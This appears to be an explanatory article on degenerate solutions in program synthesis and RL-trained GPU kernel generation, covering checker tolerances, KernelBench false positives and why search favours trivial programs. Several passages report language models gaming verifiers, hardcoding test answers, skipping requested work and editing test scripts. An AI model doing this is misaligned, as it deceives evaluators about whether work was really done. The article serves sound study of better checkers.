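# Degenerate solutions in learned program synthesis: constant outputs, memorised statistics and identity functions, and how to block them

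## How programs are learned from tests and scores

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. *Program Synthesis*, a survey by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, traces the goal to the beginnings of AI in the 1950s and lists software engineering, biological discovery and data cleaning among its uses today. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe several forms the specification can take, including a logical formula, a reference implementation (a trusted program whose outputs the new one must match) and pairs of inputs and outputs.

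Learned program synthesis uses a score on data to guide the search for a program. MIT's course *Introduction to Program Synthesis* treats machine learning as a special case of program synthesis, since fitting a function to a dataset is also a way of finding a program from examples. Guiding the search by score can produce degenerate solutions, which are programs that score well without doing the computation the task's author wanted.

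### A task with three examples

Suppose someone wants a function and supplies three pairs: 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, 3 gives 6. Most people would answer f(x) = 2x. But the pairs fit

f(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

just as well for every number c, because the added product is zero at 1, 2 and 3. With c = 0 the function turns 4 into 8. With c = 1 it turns 4 into 14. More examples don't remove the problem, since each new pair only adds one more factor to the product. A program can also skip arithmetic altogether: compare the input with three stored numbers, return the stored answer on a match, and return 0 for anything else.

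So infinitely many programs fit the pairs, and the pairs give no reason to prefer doubling. That preference has to come from somewhere else, such as the programming language, the order in which the search tries programs, or a penalty on long programs.

### Four kinds of search

Enumeration generates programs in a fixed order, usually shortest first, and stops at the first one that fits. If the language contains only x, 1 and addition, the search tries x and then 1, which are wrong on all three pairs, then 1 + 1 and x + 1, which are each right on the first pair only, and then x + x, which fits. *Search-based Program Synthesis*, by Alur, Singh and colleagues, defines the general problem as finding a program that agrees with all the examples and fits a syntactic template, which is a grammar that limits the allowed expressions. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, so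 practical tools often use a constraint solver. The tool translates "some program in this grammar produces these outputs" into a logical formula, and the solver looks for a program that makes the formula true. Some tools also search for an input on which the candidate fails and add it to the examples. FlashFill, the Excel feature that completes a column from a few filled cells, came out of this research.

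Genetic programming replaces the ordered list with a population. *Behavioral Program Synthesis*, by Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly, describes it as a random, repeated cycle of generating and testing. The computer writes a batch of random programs, runs each on the tests, favours the better ones as parents, and makes the next generation by swapping pieces between two parents or altering one. Selection relies only on the score, which contains very little information about a program's behaviour. In the 6-bit multiplexer, a standard exercise, two input bits choose which of the other four to output. There are 64 possible inputs and therefore 2^64 possible behaviours, but conventional genetic programming reduces each behaviour to one number between 0 and 64.

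A neural network can learn to guess programs from examples. Large collections of small programs with matching examples are rare, so researchers make their own by sampling random programs from a small language, running each on random inputs, and recording the results. The network then learns to predict the program from the input-output pairs, or to predict which operations an enumerative search should try first. Given the three pairs above, such a network would favour doubling if doubling was common among its training programs, so the missing preference comes from whoever wrote the sampler.

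The programs a large language model tends to write depend mostly on the human-written code it was trained on. Such a model can be used in an evolutionary loop, where it reads good earlier candidates from an archive and writes variants, a checker scores the variants, and the best go back into the archive. Researchers have used this kind of search to write GPU kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processor. The search is expensive, and *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of one such system at about $15 per kernel.

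The other way is to change the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes candidates, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates the output. In *MusaCoder* (2026), for example, the whole reward comes from compiling, running and checking the generated kernels. Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 answers for each task when they trained one answer at a time, and converted each score r into an "advantage":

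advantage = (r − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A single success among many failures has a large effect. If fifteen answers score 0 and one scores 1, each failure gets an advantage of about −0.26, and the successful answer gets about 3.9 regardless of how it succeeded.

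### How a checker scores a candidate

The simplest verdict is pass or fail: a program counts only if it passes every test. That gives a search nothing to climb, since a program with one wrong symbol scores the same as random text. Partial credit counts the tests that a program passes, and numerical error adds up how far its outputs lie from the right ones. The two can disagree. For the doubling task:

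| Program | Verdict | Tests passed | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | pass | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 2x + 1 | fail | 0 of 3 | 3 |
| always 4 | fail | 1 of 3 | 4 |

Partial credit ranks "always 4" above 2x + 1, although 2x + 1 is one small edit away from the answer. Total error narrowly ranks 2x + 1 higher. Krawiec and colleagues note that evolution tends to produce programs that pass the easiest tests first, and that there may be no small change that improves those programs' scores.

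Partial credit can also reward stages of the work instead of tests, and this has its own trouble. Baronio and colleagues tried paying their model for kernels that merely compiled or ran. The model then over-optimised for those stages and produced kernels that compiled without being correct. They settled on a score with no credit for incorrect kernels:

score = 0.3 + (time of the baseline / time of the kernel) if the kernel is correct, and 0 otherwise

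A correct kernel at half the baseline's speed earns 0.8, and one at twice the speed earns 2.3.

Graders for kernels now usually follow this order, checking correctness before measuring speed. The grader in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) compiles the kernel, requires every output element on every test input to be within 0.001 of the reference, and only then measures speed. *KernelZero* (2026) likewise times a kernel only after it passes the numerical check, and *MusaCoder* also caps the bonus for anomalously high speedups. This order is sensible, but it relies heavily on the correctness check, because a false positive (a wrong program that the checker accepts) also earns the speed bonus, and a program that skips the work can be extremely fast.

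### The numerical check

Two correct programs seldom agree to the last digit. Computers round, and adding the same thousand numbers in a different order rounds differently. A checker therefore has to forgive some error, its tolerance. The common rule comes from PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, and PyTorch's *torch.allclose* page gives it in full. With a candidate's output in first place and the reference in second, every element must satisfy

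|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

Here atol is a fixed allowance, and rtol sets a further allowance proportional to the size of the reference value. If both are 0.01, a reference value of 5 allows an error of 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, so 5.05 passes and 5.07 fails. For a reference value of 0.001, the allowance is 0.01001, about ten times the value.

*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) lists the default tolerances of a related PyTorch function. The rtol is 0.0000013 for ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.001 or 0.016 for the two common 16-bit formats, and the atol is 0.00001 for all three. The paper also estimates, from the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, that developers loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

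A strict tolerance rejects good programs as well as bad ones. In *MKEvolve* (2026), an absolute tolerance (atol) of 0.001 rejected every correct output of an attention block, a multi-step component of language models. An atol of 0.01 was usable but missed two of five planted bugs. For operations like this one, no single threshold on the final output both accepts correct programs and catches all the bugs.

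### KernelBench

Much of the recent evidence on degenerate programs comes from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 neural-network tasks. In each task, a language model receives a reference implementation in PyTorch and must write a replacement, with its own GPU kernels, that gives the same outputs in less time. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix product. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, where a good programmer would fuse several steps into one kernel. Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures.

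To judge an answer, the checker draws five random inputs, runs both programs on them and compares the outputs. If all five match, it times both programs, with 100 timed runs after three warm-up runs. The headline metric is

fast_p = the fraction of tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup over the baseline exceeds p

If a model writes correct kernels for 60 of 100 tasks and 25 of those kernels run faster than PyTorch, its fast_0 is 60% and its fast_1 is 25%.

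No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree on all inputs, so Ouyang and colleagues tested each kernel on five random inputs. To check whether five was enough, they ran 100 generated kernels through both five trials and 100 trials. Fifty kernels passed every trial in both tests, 19 returned wrong values in every trial, and the rest crashed, failed to compile or returned outputs of the wrong shape. No kernel was right only some of the time, which is decent evidence that a sixth input of the same kind would add little. The check provides no evidence about inputs of a different kind, because all 100 trials drew from the same source.

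*KernelBench* also deliberately keeps the input shapes fixed. In its introduction to the benchmark, Scaling Intelligence Lab explains that it wanted specialised kernels cheaply and quickly, and did not ask for code that works at every size. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) finds that the other main benchmarks of this family also use one shape and a small sample of inputs.

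Results from different years are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark has changed. Scaling Intelligence Lab originally set both tolerances to 0.01. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) examines a version that uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and keeps 0.01 for 16-bit formats. The matrix-product example in the original paper draws inputs from a normal distribution, so about half are negative, whereas *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test as drawing them uniformly between 0 and 1, so none are negative. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* update also enlarged many problems, because some had finished in microseconds and the fixed time needed to launch a kernel had dominated the measurement.

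The verdicts matter because people use them to rank models. In early 2025 the best model on level 1, DeepSeek R1, beat ordinary PyTorch on 12% of tasks. By September 2026 Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the 56 level-1 problems they counted, with independently verified speedups on 22 of them. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) used the benchmark to estimate how far AI can automate kernel engineering, and the UK AI Security Institute's *KernelBench* offers it as a ready-made evaluation. The ranking depends heavily on the baseline and tests. When Zhang and colleagues used a faster baseline and stricter tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, slower than PyTorch.

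The verdicts also serve as training rewards. I think this use is more serious, because an error in the checker then affects what the model learns. Baronio and colleagues trained on 180 KernelBench tasks and raised the share of new tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%. They had to add their own rules against cheating to the benchmark's check. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), another project that trains models by reinforcement learning, also adds such checks when it evaluates on all three levels. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that the standard check was wrong to accept 39.5% of a set of accepted kernels, judged by requirements that involve no tolerance, such as giving the same output on repeated runs or handling other input shapes. Some of these failures are harsh to count against KernelBench, which does not require kernels to handle other shapes.

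Three trivial programs recur among the false positives:

- A constant program returns the same value, such as 4, for every input.
- A program built on a memorised statistic returns something stored from its training data, such as the average answer or the table 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → 6.
- An identity function returns its input unchanged, which is the right answer for "absolute value" as long as no test input is negative.

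## What makes a solution degenerate

Whether a program is degenerate depends on the checker and the author's intention as well as on the program itself. "Return 0" correctly counts the negative numbers in a list of squares, but it is useless for summing the list. The identity function is a degenerate solution for absolute value if the author wanted it to work for negative numbers too but tested only positive ones. If the author adds −3 to the tests, the checker rejects the program, which is then simply wrong. If the author only meant to process lengths, which are never negative, the program was correct from the start.

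Whether a solution is degenerate depends on what the person who set the task intended. NIST, the US standards agency, judges cheating in AI evaluations the same way, by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. This makes the term "degenerate" usable for evolutionary search, which has no understanding to examine. The drawback is that people who set tasks leave much of what they want unwritten. For example, hardly anyone who asks for a sorted list adds that the output should contain the same numbers as the input.

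### Three cases and their repairs

| Case | The program | The checker | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | does not do what the author asked | accepts it | the checker |
| Collapsed task | is right on every input, because the task has become trivial | accepts it, correctly | the task |
| Partial credit | is openly wrong | fails it but awards points | the score |

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known false positive in sorting. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg, a system that repairs buggy programs by evolving changes to them, a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because the tests counted an empty list as being in order. The tests also needed to check that the output contained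 the input's numbers.

Language models have exploited a similar gap in logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) described some trains to models and asked for a rule that identifies the eastbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and a checker that only compared labels accepted the list. Renaming the trains before the check exposes the trick, because a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works.

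A stricter checker can't fix a collapsed task, because the trivial program is correct. Some KernelBench tasks chained operations that cancelled out. One type averaged a list of numbers down to a single number and then applied a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so every output was 1. Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired such tasks by reordering operations or restoring missing ones, and replaced a task only when it couldn't find a fix. Zhang and colleagues dropped three tasks whose correct answer is always zero. They kept three others because the outputs still depend on the input, even though algebra removes most of the work and the best kernels run more than ten times as fast as PyTorch. Spotting such a cancellation would be useful in production code, and it is a problem here only because the benchmark is meant to measure kernel writing.

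Partial credit works differently, since nobody mistakes the program for a solution. In *Prebiotic Functional Programs*, Vimal, Mathis and colleagues (2025) simulate a "soup" of several thousand small programs that collide at random, producing new programs when one takes another as its input. To steer the soup towards addition, they add test functions. Each carries a single test, such as whether 2 and 3 give 5, and outputs copies of any program that passes. A program that always returns 5 would pass that test and be copied, perhaps 100 times at the setting that worked for addition. They call such programs trickster functions and report that generous copying can let them take over the soup. Each test checks its one sum accurately, but a single pass earns too many copies. A test function that checked several sums before copying anything would reward luck less, but it would also give less help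 to programs that are halfway to addition.

The same program can fall under different cases depending on the tests and the task. "Always 4" earns a third of the marks on the three doubling tests from the previous section. If the author deletes the tests on 1 and 3, it becomes a false positive. If the task is to count the corners of a square with side x, it is correct and the task is trivial.

Some kernels give correct outputs on every input of a sound task without doing the work requested. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* lists code that calls the existing PyTorch operator, code that defines a new kernel but never runs it, and code that runs the kernel but discards the result. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, measured how common this is when models are asked for kernels in the FlyDSL language. Qwen3.7-Max reached 84.8% correctness,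 but its FlyDSL adoption was only 43.8%. These programs are false positives because the task's author asked for a new kernel as well as correct outputs, and the checker tested only the outputs.

### Two criteria that do not work

Checking whether a program ignores its input doesn't require knowing what anyone intended, but it is an unreliable test for degeneracy. Vimal and colleagues reject any candidate that never refers to its arguments, and they found this efficient in practice. They also point out that their rules would not suit every target, such as a function of three arguments that should always return zero. The test also misses degenerate programs that read their input, such as identity functions and lookup tables, and constant programs that mention it, such as 4 + 0·x.

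Failure on inputs outside the tests is also a poor definition of degeneracy, because it covers programs with ordinary bugs as well as the empty-list "sort". Sarkar collected nine kernels with mistakes typical of language models. All nine passed a benchmark-style check and failed a stricter one, and a faulty softmax gave wrong results in only 10 of 30 trials. The definition also misses degenerate programs that are correct on every input, such as the constant answer to a collapsed task and the "new" kernel that just calls PyTorch.

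### Overfitting

Failing outside the tests is closer to a definition of overfitting than of degeneracy. *Automatic Programming* (2024) describes overfitted code as code that returns the expected output for the given examples but not for other inputs, and attributes this to an incomplete specification. A program is overfitted if it does worse on unseen inputs than on seen ones, but whether it is degenerate depends on what it does. A lookup-table program is both, while a kernel that returns zeros on a task whose answer is always zero is degenerate but not overfitted.

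One of GPT-5.5's kernels overfits without being degenerate. To normalise data, it computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is algebraically correct and needs only one pass over the data. On the standard inputs, between 0 and 1, the error stayed below 0.0001. When Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs, the largest error was 0.236, because subtracting two large and nearly equal numbers loses most of the accurate digits. A human programmer could easily make this mistake, and the kernel needs a better formula.

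A kernel written by Kimi K2.6 is harder to classify. The task is to average a loss over a 32,768 by 32,768 table of predictions, multiplying each prediction by the target for its column, but the kernel uses the target for its row. On random data the average is almost the same, so the kernel passed even the stricter tests. Zhang and colleagues class it as a genuine hack and report that the model wrote a correct kernel once they removed the test inputs from the prompt. But one rewritten kernel is weak evidence about the cause, and the original does compute a loss from the predictions, so "indexing bug" seems a better description.

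Some programs are only partly degenerate. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, describe "heuristic solutions" that search exhaustively when the input is small and return a fixed answer, such as 0, when it is large. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, submitted heuristic solutions for 20.7% of 145 well-specified problems and hardcoded test answers for 2.1%. Gabor and colleagues don't count the heuristics as reward hacking, because a model that can't solve a problem may be offering its best effort. That is a reasonable view of the model's conduct, but the branch for large inputs is still a constant program.

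### Tampering and reward hacking

In another GenProg experiment, the test function scored each program by comparing its output with target outputs stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which the test function gave every program a perfect score. Unlike the empty-list program, which exploited a gap in an intact checker, this one damaged the checker itself. Adding test cases does not prevent such damage, but storing the files where programs cannot access them does. *TestJack* (2026), on auditing coding benchmarks, accordingly rates confirmed tampering as critical and special treatment of test inputs one level lower.

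Tampering with the tests is an act by the model, so it can occur even when the program is correct. Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini edited the test script on a problem even though its solution passed the original script. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to the test files as reward hacking, regardless of the outcome, but does not count reading them.

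Reward hacking is the broadest of these terms. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use it for cases where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal (a proxy) leads to poor results on the goal itself. Their formal definition concerns the policies of an agent, but it carries over to programs. A proxy is hackable if there are two programs a and b with

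true(a) < true(b) and proxy(a) > proxy(b)

so that the proxy prefers the worse program. The kernel score in the previous section allows this. A correct kernel at the baseline's speed earns 1.3, and a false positive at ten times that speed earns 10.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is always hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every imperfect score therefore leaves room for reward hacking, whether or not a search finds it.

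False positives from a search for high scores count as reward hacking under this definition. Partial credit also qualifies, since it ranked "always 4" above the nearly correct 2x + 1. But *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also requires the optimised policy to do worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. "Always 4" is right for one input, which is hardly worse than the random programs a genetic search begins with, so it would probably not count. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the term to systems that exploit bugs in the scoring code or subvert the task setup, and a trickster function does neither.

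Solutions to collapsed tasks mostly don't count as reward hacking. If the true goal is to produce correct outputs quickly, a kernel that returns the correct zeros fully achieves it. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute those zeros to the benchmark's specification, not to the kernels. By contrast, tampering is a special case of reward hacking according to Skalse and colleagues.

### The loop bound of 64

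Specialisation is harder to classify, because fast GPU code depends on knowing sizes in advance. One KernelBench task applies a convolution and five further operations to data with 64 channels, which are parallel layers of numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel whose main loop has a fixed bound of 64, which lets the compiler write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in registers, the chip's fastest storage. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Two language model judges, GPT-5.5 itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled it a hack, but Zhang and colleagues overruled them.

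They argue that the kernel is correct for the size the task specifies, and that a human GPU engineer would write it the same way. Testing it at other sizes would measure robustness to size changes, while the benchmark is meant to measure optimisation. They distinguish such a kernel from one that returns its input because the test values happen to be positive, which skips the operation and gives wrong outputs on valid inputs. Their extra tests therefore vary the values but not the shapes.

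The judges had a point, however, because although the loop stops early if there are fewer than 64 channels, with 100 it would silently skip the last 36 and return a plausible wrong answer. Another kernel that Zhang and colleagues cleared looks worse, because it fixes a bound of 128 to match the test configuration, while the reference program's default size is 512. At that default, it would drop three quarters of the terms from each sum. KernelBench's prompt also shows the model both the shapes and the code that generates the input values, so it is fair to ask why a model may rely on one and not the other.

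*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* agrees with the judges and requires correct results across shapes. Its collection of 19 deliberately broken kernels includes one that works at a single shape and one that returns its input. The dispute has little effect on its totals, since counting kernels that refuse a new shape outright as broken raises the share of broken kernels only from 39.5% to 41.1%.

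Production data suggest which dimensions a kernel can safely assume are bounded. In 440 shapes that Yang and colleagues took from the logs of Alibaba's AI services, the dimensions that belong to a network's architecture are fixed, while the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) ranges from one to as many as a long document contains. The channel count is architectural, so a bound of 64 is safe as long as the network stays the same, but a bound on the number of tokens could fail on the next request. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right about this kernel, but "shapes are fair game" is too broad as a rule. A ReLU kernel should not, however, assume that its inputs are positive. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it has no use if negative numbers never arrive, and nobody who asks for it can mean "for positive inputs only".

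The silent failure is a separate fault and is easy to fix. A single size check before the loop could send other sizes to general code, which would be slower but correct. The slowdown is sometimes very small. *ForgeStencil* (2026) describes automatically specialised kernels for grid calculations that ran 4.11 times as fast as the best existing code on cubic grids and 4.04 times as fast on long or thin grids that the tuning had not targeted. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), kernels for simple operations lost some of their advantage at new shapes, while those for a larger network block kept it. However, a size check does not guarantee that the specialised code is correct. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel returns its input only at the exact test shape and runs a correct kernel at every other shape.

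## Why search finds trivial programs first

No search sets out to find trivial programs, so it needs explaining that so many searches end with one. The case that a search will tend to reach them before useful programs rests on five claims:

1. Trivial programs are short, and many searches try short programs first.
2. They are common, so even a random search often hits one.
3. They earn part of the score.
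4. Small changes to them tend to lower the score, so a search that has found one tends to keep it.
5. When the score rewards speed, nothing beats a program that does no work.

Program length strongly affects which programs enumeration finds first, but it has very little effect on a language model's search. Partial credit affects any search with a graded score.

### Short programs

In a language whose smallest expressions are x, 0 and 1, x is the identity function and 0 and 1 are constant programs. An enumerative search tries these trivial programs before any that contain an operator. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) calls trying smaller programs first "common sense in program synthesis", although tools measure size differently. Some use the height of the expression tree, and others use its number of nodes (operators, variables and constants), which is one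 for each trivial program. In one of the paper's examples, counting nodes cut the search from as many as 30 million programs to at most 2,048, but the same method failed to find a 19-node solution to another task within 20 minutes.

However, a search that tries trivial programs first does not have to return them. If programs are scored only as pass or fail, a single contradicting test rules out 0, 1 or x with very little computation. The order does harm only when the tests have a gap. If the target is absolute value and no test input is negative, for example, the search accepts x at once and never reaches the correct program, which would also have passed.

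Lookup tables are an exception to the claim that search finds trivial programs first. Written as nested conditions ("if x = 1 then 2, else if x = 2 then 4, else 6"), a table for n examples needs 5n − 4 nodes. The table for the three doubling examples has 11 nodes and x + x has 3, so a search in size order finds x + x long before the table. It finds the table first only if the examples are few and the intended program is long. For example, it would reach a 19-node solution after a table of four examples (16 nodes) but before a table of five (21 nodes).

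### How common trivial programs are

A small language has few enough programs to count. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 expressions with exactly one operator (+, − or ×) and x, 0 or 1 on each side.

| Operator | Constant | Equal to x | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| − | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| × | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 7 |

Nine of the 15 constants equal 0, because subtracting anything from itself or multiplying it by 0 gives 0. The last column holds 2x, x + 1 (twice), x − 1, 1 − x, −x and x². A search that drew from this list at random would pick a trivial program 74% of the time.

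Of the 486 expressions with two operators, 242 are constants and 67 equal x, so the trivial share falls to 64%. Zero is still much easier to hit than any particular useful function. For example, 148 expressions equal 0, while 18 equal 2x.

These shares depend on the language. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, enumerated arithmetic programs in a language with no numbers, only x, the four basic operations and functions such as sine and square root. Programs can still produce constants, since x − x is 0 and exp(x − x) is 1. But only two of the nine one-operator expressions are constants (x − x and x / x), and none equals x. Voigt and colleagues also found that the number of expressions grew much faster with length than the number of distinct functions, so most functions can be written in many ways.

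For some machines the bias towards constants is close to total. Langdon (2002), in *Convergence Rates for the Distribution of Program Outputs*, studied random linear programs, which are lists of instructions that each read some memory and overwrite some. As these programs get longer, the distribution of their scores settles to a limit. On ordinary machines, according to Langdon (2018), in *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal*, a long random program almost certainly computes a constant. This is despite constants making up only 2^m of the 2^(m·2^n) possible functions with n input bits and m output bits. For the 6-bit multiplexer, only two of the 2^64 possible functions are constants.

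Random programs tend to return constants because most instructions destroy information. AND, for example, returns 0 for three of its four input pairs, and the result doesn't record which of the three it was. Once two inputs have led to the same memory contents, the program must return the same answer for both. In a tutorial, Langdon describes a machine with one bit of memory and four instructions: CLEAR sets the bit to 0, SET makes it 1, TOGGLE flips it, and NOP leaves it alone. The result depends on the input only if the program contains no CLEAR or SET. If each instruction is chosen at random, the chance of that is (1/2)^L for L instructions. At ten instructions, only about one program in a thousand still depends on its input, and the others are constants, half of them 0 and half 1.

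*The distribution of amorphous computer outputs* extends the result to machines whose instruction set is random. In a later paper, Langdon adds that the few functions that aren't constant are mostly simple.

The result holds only under conditions that exclude a lot of practical code. First, the instructions must lose information. Langdon shows that with reversible gates, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs, every reversible function becomes equally likely instead. Second, the program must be able to overwrite its own input. If the input is write-protected, a late instruction can read it again, and constants no longer dominate. Expression trees work this way because any leaf can be x however large the tree grows, which fits the fall from 74% to 64% in the counts above. Most code that people write can also reread its arguments. The programs may also have to be extremely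 long, although Boolean instructions such as AND and OR get close to the limit much sooner. For ordinary languages, the better guide is probably the counts for small programs, which suggest that trivial programs are common but don't make up nearly all programs.

### Bias towards simple outputs

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a more general argument. They consider any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, feed it random inputs, and bound the probability of each output x:

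P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K(x) − b)

Here K(x) estimates the complexity of x, usually from how well it compresses, and a and b are constants that depend on the procedure. With a = 1 and b = 0, an output of complexity 10 has a probability of at most about one in a thousand, and an output of complexity 20 at most about one in a million. The bound applies to program search if we treat the program's text as the random input and its list of answers on the tests as the output. A constant program's list, such as 0, 0, 0, 0, compresses about as well as any list can.

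Dingle and colleagues require the procedure to be simple and nonlinear, with many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. It must also not produce many pseudorandom strings, which look complex to a compressor although a short program can generate them. An interpreter for a small language plausibly meets these conditions. It certainly has far more inputs (programs) than outputs (functions). *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) counts 6.4 × 10^13 programs of six instructions for 256 Boolean functions of three variables, or about 250 billion programs per function on average.

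The bound did well in tests on quite different systems. In a model of how RNA molecules fold, fewer than 0.1% of the shapes accounted for half of all sequences, and the probable shapes were simple. The bound failed, as predicted, for a procedure based on a 32 by 32 grid of random numbers. Some outputs were still far more likely than others, but they weren't the simple ones, because which outputs were likely depended on the arbitrary numbers in the grid. Later work has found the bias in more systems, and *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists finite state machines and deep neural networks among them. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink derives a bias that grows exponentially with depth for layered networks of Boolean functions. There is still no complete account of which systems show the bias, as *Multiclass classification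 utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) acknowledges.

This supports the claim that trivial programs are common, but less strongly than it may seem. The formula is only an upper bound, so some simple outputs are rare. Simple outputs can also be likely individually but unlikely as a group. If one simple output has probability 1/100 and 10,000 complex ones have 1/20,000 each, the simple one is 200 times as likely as any single complex one, but half of all draws still give a complex output. Simple outputs also need not be trivial. The answers 2, 4, 6, 8 compress well too, so the bias favours the intended program if its behaviour is simple. The bias hurts when the intended answers are complicated and the checker accepts simple ones.

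### What a constant earns

Suppose the correct answers on n tests are y₁ to yₙ and a program returns the same number c every time. The best c depends on how the checker measures error.

Under mean squared error, the program's loss is

L(c) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)²

The derivative of the mean squared error with respect to a constant output c, −(2/n) Σ (yᵢ − c), is zero when c is the mean of the answers. The remaining error is then their variance. *A New Deterministic Technique for Symbolic Regression* (2019) uses this step in its search for formulas that fit data. It calculates the best constant for a position in the formula and replaces what is there with that constant if the error falls.

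For absolute error, raising the constant c by a tiny amount d adds d to the error for every answer below c and subtracts d for every answer above it. The total stops falling when as many answers lie below c as above it, so the best constant is the median.

When each answer is scored as right or wrong (0-1 loss), a program that always outputs the same answer is right as often as that answer occurs, so the best constant is the most common answer. In a diagnosis task where 95% of the patients are healthy, a program that always outputs "healthy" is right 95% of the time.

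Log loss applies when the program outputs a probability q that the answer is yes. If a share p of the answers are yes, the average loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) to zero gives q = p, so the best constant output is the base rate. When 5% of the answers are yes, always answering 0.05 has a loss of about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for always answering 0.5.

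All four constants are memorised statistics, and they can differ on the same data. If the correct answers are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9, the mean is 2, while the median and the most common answer are both 0:

| Program | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 2 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 100% |
| always 0 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 40% |

A program that does the whole computation correctly and then mistakenly adds 4 has a mean squared error of 16. That is worse than the error of "always 2", so a search guided by this score will prefer the constant. For the same reason, a score means little until it is compared with the best constant's score. Under strict pass-or-fail scoring, neither program gets any credit.

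### What copying earns

An identity function can do better than any constant if the input resembles the answer. Let the input x and the target y have the same mean and the same variance s², and let r be the correlation between them. Since the means cancel, the mean squared error of returning x is the variance of the difference:

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

Returning the mean leaves an error of s², so copying is better when 2(1 − r) < 1, that is, when r exceeds 1/2.

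Successive values of a slowly changing quantity, such as hourly temperature, can easily have a correlation of r = 0.9. Copying the previous value then leaves an error of 0.2s², which is 80% lower than the error from predicting the mean, and requires no computation. The best straight-line prediction, r·x + (1 − r)·mean, leaves s²(1 − r²) = 0.19s². So a search that has found the identity function gains almost nothing from learning the best line, and any further progress has to come from a more complicated program. At r = 0.3, copying leaves an error of 1.4s², which is clearly worse than the s² from predicting the mean.

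### Local optima

A search picks up a trivial program because the program earns credit, and stays there because the program is a local optimum. No single small change improves a local optimum, even though a better program exists further away. In the doubling task, scored by mean squared error, suppose the search has reached "always 4". A single change can replace a number or variable with another, or attach a new one with +, − or ×.

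| Program | Outputs for 1, 2, 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 6.67 |
| x | 1, 2, 3 | 4.67 |
| x + 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 4.67 |
| x + 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 |
| x + x | 2, 4, 6 | 0 |

No single change lowers the error of the program "always 4". Replacing 4 with 2 raises the error, and so does adding x. Making both changes gives x + 2, which has a much lower error, and one more change turns that into x + x. A search that keeps only improvements won't get past "always 4" unless it makes the first two changes in one step.

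Search can take a very long time to find a program that needs several changes before its score rises. Suppose a program needs three changes, and a mutation has one chance in 100 of making any particular one. If each change in turn raises the score, selection can keep them one by one, and this takes about 300 tries. If the score rises only once all three are in place, and each try draws all three at random, the chance of success is one in a million per try.

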